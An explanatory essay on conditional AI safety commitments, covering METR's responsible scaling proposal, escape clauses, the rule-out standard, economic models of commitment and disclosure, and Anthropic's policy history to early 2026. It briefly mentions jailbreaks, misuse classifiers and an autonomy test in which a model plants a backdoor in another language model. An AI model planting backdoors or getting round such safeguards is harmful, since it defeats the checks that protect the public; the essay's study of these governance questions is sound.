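# How organisations publish conditional safety commitments when the future is uncertain

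## What a conditional safety commitment contains

A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, is a published statement that an organisation will take a stated action if a stated condition comes true. Organisations make these commitments when they expect a danger but cannot say when it will arrive. In artificial intelligence, the organisations that make them are mostly frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no figure for model size or computing power, because the boundary moves as the technology does.

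A frontier developer normally puts its conditional commitments in a safety framework, a document that sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The risks they cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

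Holden Karnofsky gave the basic form of a conditional safety commitment in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. X is the capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the commitment takes effect (Karnofsky calls it a tripwire). The form suits dangers that a developer can prevent in advance. Karnofsky thought it a poor fit for harms that build up over many small incidents, and the World Internet Conference likewise recommends setting thresholds in advance for cases where consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse.

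### Origins

*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, by METR's policy director, Chris Painter (2025), traces the idea to early 2023, when METR formulated it with advice from Paul Christiano and others. METR, then called ARC Evals, published the proposal that September in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wanted each developer to state the level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and the point at which going further would be too dangerous. A good policy would cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability.

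The policy was attractive because people could agree on it even if they disagreed about the danger. Someone who expected dangerous models soon would expect the safeguards, or the halt, to come soon, while a sceptic would expect little beyond some testing. METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and in October 2023 it edited the page after readers worried that it was offering a substitute for regulation.

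Anthropic published the first such policy that same September, and OpenAI published a beta version of its own in December. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on the major companies to lay out "if-then" commitments for the period before regulation was complete. Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, wrote his 2024 primer to explain it to newcomers and described the effort as "experimenting and prototyping". Proposals for laws have since taken the same form. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a block on training or deploying models past certain thresholds without matching gains in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

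METR and Karnofsky both suggested that companies include an escape clause, which states when a company may depart from its commitment. A company that later wrote one was therefore following their original suggestion.

### The six parts

A complete commitment has a condition, a test for whether the condition holds, a required action, a fallback if that action is not ready, an escape clause, and a rule about who may change the text. Published frameworks often lack one or more of these, and the gaps matter more than a framework's tone.

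Karnofsky's example of a condition is unusually exact. The model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Companies have mostly written looser conditions. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, objected to phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" because they leave too much room for interpretation once easy tests stop giving clear answers. However, one researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. For example, a score on a biology quiz is easy to check, but a model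 might reach it by recalling textbook facts that don't help with laboratory work. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework falls between these approaches. It sets no score, but it specifies that the model's help to a novice is measured against the tools available in 2021.

The ideal test would give novices the model and some equipment, tell them to make a weapon, and count how many succeed. Nobody can run that test, so evaluators use less realistic substitutes, which Karnofsky describes in the Carnegie Endowment primer. They can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play a future model over chat to learn where advice helps most, then build quick tests from the transcripts. Most often they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. These quick tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from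 the threshold, but one that passes isn't necessarily near it. Developers can also underrate a model by prompting it badly or denying it tools. For both reasons, a careful developer adds a buffer and acts when a test suggests that the threshold is close. Anthropic's first policy, for example, set its tests to trigger somewhat below the level of real concern.

The action usually has two parts, which are stopping users from getting the dangerous help and stopping outsiders from stealing the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and a thief could use them to remove its training to refuse. It matters a great deal whether the company promises an effort or a result. Any attempt fulfils a promise such as "We will try to break our own safeguards", whereas Karnofsky's version requires that a determined person reliably fail to extract the advice. A framework can also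 list good safeguards without tying them to thresholds, as Google DeepMind's did in 2024 by leaving the choice of safeguard to be decided case by case.

A conditional commitment also covers what the company will do if the safeguard is not ready. METR's 2023 proposal treats deployment and development separately. A developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. A developer that cannot secure the weights must protect them as well as it can and stop developing further models of that kind. A promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are in place is called a pause commitment, and companies differ in how much they promise to pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Amazon promises several times not to deploy a model without adequate safeguards but never promises to halt development, and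 that some of its wording covers only public release. Amazon could keep all of these promises while continuing to train the model and use it internally. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development, and the two groups are not the same companies.

METR designed its escape clause to address the fear that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. A developer could continue if it believed that the risk from other companies' progress was unacceptably high and it had exhausted every other remedy, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky also gives a short version, under which a company may stop complying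 if someone outside the commitment is close to building a more capable model. Unlike the short version, METR's clause requires a company to admit that its work is unsafe, which ought to discourage casual use, though METR's 2023 list of who must be told leaves out the public. Painter included the public when he described the clause in 2025, and he conceded that companies' duties in such an emergency still needed working out, including what would count as advocating state intervention.

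The last part of a conditional safety commitment is the power to amend it. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. Karnofsky (2024) makes a decent argument for this in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, likening early commitments to a minimum viable product that a company tests and improves. But a company that can rewrite its text at will has a second, unconditional escape clause. In 2023, METR proposed that changes should not be rushed or opaque and that outsiders should have a chance to criticise them. Revisions can remove a commitment, as when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge by revising its policy in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

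### Showing danger and showing safety

The rule-out standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must assume that a model has crossed a threshold unless it can show otherwise. Suppose a model outscores trained biologists on a set of questions about pathogens, but nobody has yet run a laboratory trial with novices. A company that has promised to act when tests show danger may release the model, because the tests have not shown danger. With the same evidence, a company bound by the rule-out standard must add the safeguards or run the trial before release.

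Bengio and colleagues give the main argument for the stricter rule. They write that tests can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", because a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one or after further training. They therefore reject the presumption that a model is "safe unless proven unsafe" and want developers to make a structured argument for safety, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. *Taking control* (2023), written for the UK's AI Safety Summit, also called for affirmative evidence of safety, and went further by arguing that responsible scaling and other voluntary commitments would not be enough.

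Taken literally, the standard is impossible to meet. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that probably nobody will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. His practical substitute is the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that succeeds at the task might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test would be left to show whether it is, so Karnofsky concludes that the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

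A drawback of the rule-out standard is that a harmless model can trigger the safeguards simply because the available tests have become too easy for it. METR warned in 2023 against tests that constantly raise false alarms, and noted that the ability to help with bioweapons will probably arrive together with valuable abilities in medicine. Painter said in early 2025 that, for almost every kind of threat, it was getting harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several developers said during 2025 that they could not rule out having crossed a threshold. When such a commitment starts to bind therefore depends partly on how good the tests are, so a developer that wants to delay it has a reason to fund better ones, which seems a good incentive to create.

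### Forecast, goal and promise

Frameworks mix three kinds of statement that fail in different ways. "We expect models to reach this level by 2028" is a forecast. If 2028 passes without such a model, the company was mistaken, but nobody has grounds to complain. "We aim to have the safeguard by 2028, and will report on our progress" is a public goal, which the company does not promise to meet. If it misses the goal, it owes an explanation. "If a model reaches this level, we will not release it without the safeguard" is a promise, and a company that releases the model anyway has broken it.

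A conditional safety commitment contains no date, so a company can make one without knowing the future. This also means the company can keep it for years just by running tests, and until the condition is met, outsiders cannot tell whether the company would act as promised.

A few small words can change a sentence from one kind to another. Organisations usually do this by hedging, which means using wording that makes a statement less binding on its author, such as "aim to", "may" or "where appropriate". For instance, xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

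### One commitment, written four ways

An invented company wants to deal with the risk that its models help someone make a biological weapon. It could publish a firm promise:

> Before every release, we will test whether the model can guide a science graduate with no laboratory experience through making a dangerous pathogen. Unless we can show that it cannot, we will keep it from all users, including our own staff, until an outside team has tried and failed for a month to get such help from it, and until our security can stop a criminal group from copying the weights. We will not train a more capable model while either safeguard is missing. We will announce any change to this text ninety days before it takes effect.

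Outsiders may expect a halt, and they can recognise a breach if the company releases without the outside team's verdict. The company bears the burden of proof. However, it can still change the commitment at ninety days' notice, so outsiders cannot expect it to be permanent. They must also trust the company's interpretation of its own tests until it publishes the results.

The company could keep all of that and add an escape clause:

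> We may continue if another developer is about to release a comparable model without these safeguards and we have asked the government to intervene. On the day we continue, we will tell our staff, our board, the authorities and the public that we consider our own work unsafe.

Now the outsider also has to watch the company's competitors, because the company will wait if it is well ahead but may not if a rival is close. Amodei said in his November 2026 essay, as WPXI reported, that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the part of the condition about rivals could be met much of the time. In return, the clause's second sentence gives the outsider a warning. Without that sentence, nobody outside the company could distinguish a use of the clause from a breach.

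As a public goal, the same concern might read:

> By the end of 2027 we aim to have safeguards that stop novices from getting help with dangerous pathogens from our models. We will report our progress every six months.

This commitment includes a deadline and a series of reports, so an outsider can learn more from it about the company's present work than from the firm promise. But it gives no reason to expect a pause, because the company could release a dangerous model in mid-2027, report honestly that the safeguards were behind schedule, and still have done everything it said it would.

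Finally, the company could publish nothing. It may be withholding a detailed internal plan, or it may have no plan at all, and outsiders can't tell which. They can expect only what the law, the company's customers and its own interests would make it do anyway.

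## The trade-off between promising, hedging and saying nothing

Economists studied this trade-off long before AI companies faced it, mostly by looking at central banks and at sellers who know more than their customers. Their models explain why an organisation might restrict its own future choices, when it should allow itself exceptions, and what readers can infer from a vague statement or from none. The models' assumptions only partly fit AI developers.

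### Why a good plan may not last

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of a flood plain to show that the best plan at the outset can be one that its author will later want to abandon. A government that wants to keep houses off the plain should announce that it will never build dams there, since sensible people would then live elsewhere. But once houses exist, the government will want to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. The Nobel Prize's background paper (2004) on Kydland and Prescott's work calls this a time consistency problem.

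Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, at every date, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that the government will choose in the same way later. They show that a consistent policy is usually not the optimal one. In their two-period version, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, people respond with decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. X₁ and X₂ are the functions that give people's responses. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as fixed and chooses π₂ so that

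∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that could bind itself in advance would add another term to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

The term before the brackets measures the effect of tomorrow's policy on what people do today. The government that waits ignores this effect, because by then people have already made today's decisions. The two policies are the same only if people ignore future policy when they decide, or if their early decisions make no difference to society.

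The result depends on few assumptions. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on what is good for society and that people's forecasts are right on average, although they say the problem arises even when policy is only partly predictable. Nobody in the model is short-sighted, and Kydland and Prescott deny that policymakers need rules because they are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, which have no conflicting goals. So a company can make a safety promise sincerely and still want to break it when the time comes.

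An AI developer gets many of the benefits of a promise early. Cautious researchers may join the company, and legislators may feel less urgency. By the time a dangerous model exists, the company already has most of those benefits, while a halt would immediately cost it revenue. As in the flood plain example, if investors and customers expect that the company will never stop, they will plan around its next model, which makes stopping more expensive. The temptation to break the promise is probably stronger than in the original economic model, because a company also has shareholders whose interests differ from the public's.

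Kydland and Prescott proposed choosing a rule that performs well and making it hard to abandon. They wanted rules simple enough that a deviation would be "obvious", and a slow process for changing them except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, a two-year delay before any new rule took effect. The ninety days' notice in the invented company's firm promise is a shorter version of this delay.

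Their paper mostly sets uncertainty aside. It notes that a rule can let the action depend on observable events. A conditional commitment is a rule of this kind, but an organisation can only write conditions for events it has thought of.

### Why an escape clause should be expensive

In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that can change its policy at any time is therefore tempted to create surprise inflation. People come to expect this, so the country ends up with more inflation and no more jobs. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, asked how to design a central bank that keeps inflation low but can still respond to unforeseen events.

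One solution is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker then responds too little when the economy suffers a shock. In Lohmann's model, the government can dismiss the banker, but doing so also hurts the government. After a small shock, dismissal would do the government more harm than good, so the banker can ignore its wishes. The banker gives way after an extreme shock, because the government would then be better off dismissing them. If the government can choose both the banker's preferences and how much a dismissal would hurt it, this arrangement works better than either a strict banker who can't be dismissed or one who shares society's preferences. Some real institutions look similar. For example, the UK Treasury may instruct the Bank of England in extreme economic circumstances.

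The arrangement works because dismissing the strict banker is difficult but possible. If it were easy, the government would threaten it whenever it wanted a little more inflation, and nobody would expect the banker to stay strict. But the government must still be able to do it, or the banker would stay strict even through a disaster.

The admission of unsafe work in METR's escape clause is a penalty like the one for overriding the banker in Lohmann's model, whereas a company that quietly edits its framework faces almost no penalty. The comparison is imperfect because Lohmann's model has two parties, a banker who is bound and a government that decides whether to override, while an AI developer usually plays both parts.

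### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A developer promises to add a particular safeguard before releasing any model that crosses a threshold. Losses are in arbitrary units and are totalled across everyone, including the developer.

When a model crosses the threshold, there is a 0.7 probability that the rule suits the situation and the safeguard is needed. Otherwise the rule fits badly, perhaps because the danger differs from the one expected, and following it causes a loss of 40. A developer that always follows the rule therefore has an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 = 12.

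Without a rule, the developer decides case by case. In this example, it handles the cases that the rule would not have fitted perfectly. But in half of the cases that the rule would have fitted, it skips the needed safeguard under commercial pressure, causing a loss of 60. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.5 × 60 = 21, compared with 0.3 × 40 = 12 under the rule, so the rule is better. If p is the probability that the rule fits, the expected losses are equal when 40(1 − p) = 30p, which gives p = 4/7, or about 57 percent.

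Adding an escape clause that the developer loses 25 by invoking reduces the expected loss to 0.3 × 25 = 7.5. The developer gains 30 by breaking an ill-fitting rule, so it will invoke the clause when the rule fits badly. It gains only 20 by breaking a fitting rule under pressure, so it will keep its promise when the rule fits.

With any penalty between 20 and 30 for using the clause, the developer would use it in the other situation but not under commercial pressure. Above 30, the developer never uses the clause, and the loss returns to 12. A penalty below 20 does more damage. At 10, the developer would also use the clause under commercial pressure, and the loss would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.5 × (60 + 10) = 27.5. This is worse than having no rule, because the developer skips the safeguard just as often and also incurs the penalty.

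The ranking changes if the developer is bad at predicting what it will need. Here are the same calculations with a rule that fits only 40 percent of the time:

| Arrangement | Expected loss if the rule fits with probability 0.7 | Expected loss if the rule fits with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | 12 | 24 |
| No rule | 21 | 12 |
| Rule with an escape clause that costs 25 | 7.5 | 15 |

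Discretion now has the lower expected loss, 12 against 15. With the escape clause, the developer loses 25 in the six cases out of ten where the safeguard wasn't needed. Without a rule, it loses an average of 30 in the four cases out of ten where the safeguard was needed. The expected losses are equal when p, the probability that the safeguard is needed, is 5/11, or about 45 percent. The respectable argument for hedging is that a company that can't yet tell which safeguard will be right may do more harm by promising one than by waiting.

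The argument assumes that the developer behaves well half the time when nothing binds it. If it always skipped the needed safeguard, the loss under discretion in the right-hand column would be 0.4 × 60 = 24, and the escape clause would be better, with a loss of 15. So two people can agree about how uncertain the future is and still disagree about whether the developer should promise anything, because they trust it to different degrees. The developer's own estimate of its reliability does little to settle that disagreement.

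### Why readers may believe only vague claims

A company that decides against a firm promise can still describe the risk and its intentions. How much readers should believe depends on how far the company's interests differ from theirs. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender makes a statement that nobody can check, with no penalty for lying, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

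Suppose a model's risk lies anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The public wants precautions that match the risk, and the developer wants them 10 points lower. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the precautions taken and those it wants. If the public believed exact figures, a developer with a risk of 60 would report 50. The public would learn to add 10, the developer would subtract another 10, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

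But the developer can credibly say "low" or "high" if "low" covers risks from 0 to 70 and "high" covers 70 to 100. The public responds with precautions at the middle of the stated range, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A developer whose risk is exactly 70 would like precautions of 60, which is 25 away from both responses, so it gains nothing by switching words. Below 70 it prefers to say "low", and above 70 it prefers "high". "High" is also more informative than "low", because it covers a narrower range.

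With a gap of 5 points instead of 10, the developer could credibly use three categories. If the gap were 25 or more, the public would believe nothing the developer said. This matches Crawford and Sobel's general finding that the receiver learns more when the two sides' preferences are closer, at least if they settle on the most detailed equilibrium available. Crawford and Sobel also show that both sides would choose that equilibrium before the sender learns the facts. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was right.

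Even an honest company may be unable to get readers to believe anything more precise than a vague statement. If it claimed "a 3 percent risk", readers would take that to mean only "low". To be believed, the company has to change its incentives, for example by accepting a penalty for being wrong, or let someone else check its claims.

This model is about facts that only the speaker knows, so it applies only indirectly to promises. When a company writes "we will" instead of "we aim to", it is partly reporting how determined it is, which outsiders can't observe. If the stronger wording has no consequences, a company that fully intends to keep the promise and one that merely hopes to look responsible will both choose "we will", and readers can't tell them apart. The wording becomes informative once it exposes the company to consequences it wants to avoid, such as a lawsuit or an embarrassing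 admission.

### What silence suggests

Readers can demand far more of a company when they can check its statements. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may say as much or as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If he says nothing, a buyer should assume that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers expect the worst quality consistent with the statement, so the seller does best to tell them everything.

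Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. Buyers adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom acknowledged that the assumptions are strong, since buyers must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the data themselves.

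He also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst one reported. It seems sensible to read a very long safety report the same way.

Grossman extended his argument to warranties, which are closer to conditional commitments. A buyer may be unable to verify how well a manufacturer built a car but can easily see whether it breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay if it does. In Grossman's model, buyers conclude that a seller who offers less than a full warranty is hiding poor quality. A hedged safety promise invites the same suspicion, because a company that expects to have the safeguard ready would lose little by promising it firmly. The grounds for suspicion are weaker for AI, though. Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends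 only on the quality of the seller's product, whereas an AI developer may fail to have its safeguard ready because the science was harder than anyone expected.

Vagueness can be the best an honest speaker can manage in one theory and a warning sign in another. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, separates the two traditions by what the speaker can do. In the work that follows Grossman and Milgrom, speakers can withhold information but not lie. In Crawford and Sobel's model, they can also lie. So a company that is vague about something outsiders could check, such as whether it ran a particular test, deserves suspicion. Readers should infer much less if it is vague about how dangerous it privately thinks its next model will be.

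Companies do keep quiet in practice, and two well-known explanations show why readers shouldn't always assume the worst. Dye (1985) gave one in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, which examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. A manager may have no information, and outsiders can't tell, so managers with bad news can hide among those with nothing to report.

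Suppose a developer's safety score could be anything from 0 to 100, and there is an even chance that it has not run the test. In equilibrium, it publishes any score above about 41, and the public treats silence as if the score were 41. If the public were 90 percent sure the developer had run the test, the threshold would fall to 24. If it were certain, the threshold would fall to zero, as in the apple example.

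Robert Verrecchia gave the other explanation in 1983, that disclosure can harm the organisation making it. Zhu's lecture slides, *Verrecchia (1983)*, attribute the harm to competitors or others using the information. Silence then becomes ambiguous, because the news may be bad, or good but not good enough to outweigh the harm. If publishing a score harms the developer as much as losing 10 points would, the developer publishes only scores above 20, and the public treats silence as a score of 10.

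Verrecchia assumes that the cost of disclosure is the same whatever the news. This looks doubtful for AI, because a thief could learn from a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities why the model is worth stealing. If good news costs less to publish, a company with good news has less excuse for silence.

*Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) studies both explanations when investors have some private information of their own. It finds that managers still disclose only sufficiently good news, but that extra public information can lead them to disclose more, even though one might expect it to make their own disclosures redundant. If the same holds for AI, published results from outside testers could lead AI companies to disclose more.

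Silence can also reassure people rather than make them suspicious. If the law punishes companies for withholding bad news, the public may expect to hear about any problems. All of these models depend on readers noticing what is missing, and real readers may not.

### When the developer measures its own condition

The worked example assumed that everyone could see when a model crossed the threshold. In practice, the developer normally runs the tests, interprets them and announces the result. It can therefore avoid acting on its promise, without breaking it or using the escape clause, by concluding that the model is still well below the threshold. Test results are often unclear, and people under pressure to release a model may settle on the convenient interpretation in good faith.

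Return to the escape clause that cost 25, with a rule that fits 70 percent of the time. Suppose that the evidence is unclear in a share *a* of the cases where a model has crossed the threshold, and that the developer then interprets it however it likes. In those cases it behaves as if it had made no promise, so the expected loss is

7.5(1 − *a*) + 21*a*

When 40 percent of cases are unclear, the loss is 12.9, slightly more than the loss under the rigid rule when everyone could see the threshold. When all cases are unclear, the loss is 21, the same as with no rule. The wording of the promise hasn't changed, and no outsider could point to a breach. A larger penalty for using the escape clause would make matters worse, because the developer would have even more reason to decide that the threshold had not been crossed.

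The rule-out standard is one response, although its false alarms mean that the rule will fit less often. With the figures above, the standard is worth having if the safeguard is needed in more than 5 in 11 unclear cases. That threshold is high, but it falls sharply as the danger grows. If the loss from skipping a needed safeguard were 600 instead of 60, the standard would be worth having if more than 1 in 13 unclear cases needed the safeguard. The case for the standard is therefore strongest for catastrophic risks, where a company can accept many false alarms to avoid one mistake.

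Outside checks also help, even when imperfect. Suppose a developer gains 20 by using a slanted interpretation to skip a needed safeguard, but loses 50 if the slant is exposed. Slanting stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure is above 40 percent. However, the auditor has to see the underlying results, because an auditor who reads only the developer's summary has nothing to compare it with.

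Economists have studied the same difficulty in central banks, which may know things about the economy that the public does not. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe ask how much freedom society should give a central bank to act on private information when the bank is also tempted to create surprise inflation. They find that the bank should have less freedom as the temptation grows, and none if it is strong enough. They also find that a simple legal cap on inflation achieves the best possible result. The cap works even if nobody else knows what the bank knows, because the public can observe inflation.

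A developer could copy this by tying its promise to something outsiders can see. A promise not to release a model until an outside team has published its verdict leaves much less to the company's judgement than a promise not to release a model the company finds dangerous. Because a visible condition will sometimes fit the circumstances badly, the company would need the escape clause more often.

A legislature can impose a cap on a central bank, but no one enforces a voluntary promise. *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, by Halac and Yared, examines a central bank that can't bind itself and faces political pressure that the public can't see. Under the best rule, extreme pressure can push the bank into a temporary period of high inflation. The threat of such a period keeps the bank disciplined in normal times, and the prospect of returning to low inflation limits the damage during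 the lapse. For a developer, this suggests that one lapse under extreme pressure needn't end the commitment, provided that the lapse harms the company and the company has a reason to return to the rule. This is little reassurance if the lapse itself could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

A developer that runs its own tests can avoid finding out whether the condition in its commitment has been met. In Dye's model a manager lacks information by chance, but a developer decides which tests to run and when. If it suspects that a result would trigger an expensive safeguard, it can postpone the test and truthfully say that it has no evidence of danger. A promise to run named tests at stated points, with an outsider confirming that they took place, prevents this. It also makes silence about the results harder to excuse, because the public knows that the developer has them.

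## Anthropic from 2023 to early 2026: detailed near thresholds and undefined later ones

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to publish a safety framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record of what happens when models reach the capabilities that trigger a conditional commitment. The company issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025. Each described the next dangerous level of capability and the matching safeguards in some detail, and left much of what would apply at higher levels to be defined later.

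### The levels Anthropic defined

The first version (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. It covered catastrophes that a model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

| Level | Model's abilities | Protection of the weights | Protection against misuse |
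|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Resists opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, training to refuse, misuse detection |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Criminals and other non-state attackers are unlikely to succeed, and states can't succeed cheaply | Experts try to get catastrophic help from the model and fail |
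| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trains ASL-3 models | Open | Open |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A later model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it passed half of a set of autonomy tests, such as planting a backdoor in an open-source language model. Each test was supposed to take a human expert two to eight hours. Because a thief could retrain a stolen model, Anthropic also counted a model as ASL-3 if extra work, at less than 1 percent of the original training cost, would bring it to that level.

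For ASL-3, Anthropic promised results as well as effort. World-class experts had to attack the protected model, probably for many dozens of hours per topic, and fail to get useful help from it. Anthropic also had to have the security ready before it trained an ASL-3 model, because a model can be stolen before it is released.

Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that a model of the same ability would have needed without improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to trigger when a model would still need about six times its effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would therefore face another before it became dangerous.

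Anthropic promised to pause training if a test triggered before the security was ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

### Why it left ASL-4 open

The highest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist, but nobody had yet built a system above ASL-2. Anthropic thought that any definitions of the higher levels it wrote in 2023 "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". When it announced version 3 of the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had also expected some of the later safeguards, such as stopping misuse by state-level actors, to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. It had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time models needed these safeguards.

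The 2023 policy did include a rough guess that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, survive and copy itself indefinitely in the real world, or give a huge boost to a malicious AI programme. Anthropic warned that its guesses about higher levels were likely to bear "little resemblance to the final version".

Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but committed in the introduction to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". A later passage was more exact. If a model triggered the ASL-3 tests, Anthropic would, before continuing to train it, define the ASL-4 capabilities and develop tests to give warning of them. This was itself a conditional commitment, with a pause in training as the fallback.

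Outsiders therefore had firm expectations about one level but only a procedure for defining the next. Postponing the definition is a reasonable response to uncertainty, because the company will know more when it has to write one. However, by then it will also have an expensive, half-trained model, so the temptation to break its promise, which Kydland and Prescott described, will be near its strongest.

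### The first year under the policy

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy. In the entry for 15 October 2024, it reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of the policy:

- It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the sample autonomy tasks without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
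- Some tests lacked basic elicitation methods, the techniques that draw out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The missing elicitation methods seem the most serious, because a test that underestimates a model's capabilities may fail to trigger the rest of the commitment when it should.

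Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect the same day and changed the rules behind most of these problems. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It also stopped naming its tests in advance because the best ones changed too often for the board to approve each one.

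Three of the four shortfalls ended with a looser rule, but in version 2.0 Anthropic also adopted the rule-out standard, which put the burden of proof on the company.

In the review, Anthropic could recognise a three-day delay as a breach because the policy gave a deadline. If the policy had only promised to test "regularly", nobody could have identified a breach. The sixfold buffer was just as exact, but Anthropic had no reliable way to measure it.

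Anthropic also demoted the autonomy threshold to a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the abilities it described in 2023 didn't need ASL-3 protection. It had specified this threshold in detail, down to a budget of about $1,000 per attempt, but the threshold lasted only thirteen months. That supports Anthropic's argument for leaving more distant levels undefined.

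### Binding results and non-binding plans

In version 2.0, Anthropic specified what ASL-3 safeguards had to achieve and gave itself more freedom over how to achieve it. It then published "non-binding descriptions" of its planned safeguards in the log. Protection against misuse would have four layers: access controls, classifiers that check prompts and answers as they appear, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards). The security plans included fake model weights to catch intruders and a rule that more than one person must authorise access to the real ones.

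These plans turned out to be a good guide to what Anthropic built. Seven months later, it had versions of all four layers in place, as well as two-person authorisation for access to the weights. If it had built something else, outsiders could not have called that a breach, but they could have asked why. For safeguards still in development, publishing a non-binding plan seems better than withholding it or promising a design that might not work.

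### A broader escape clause

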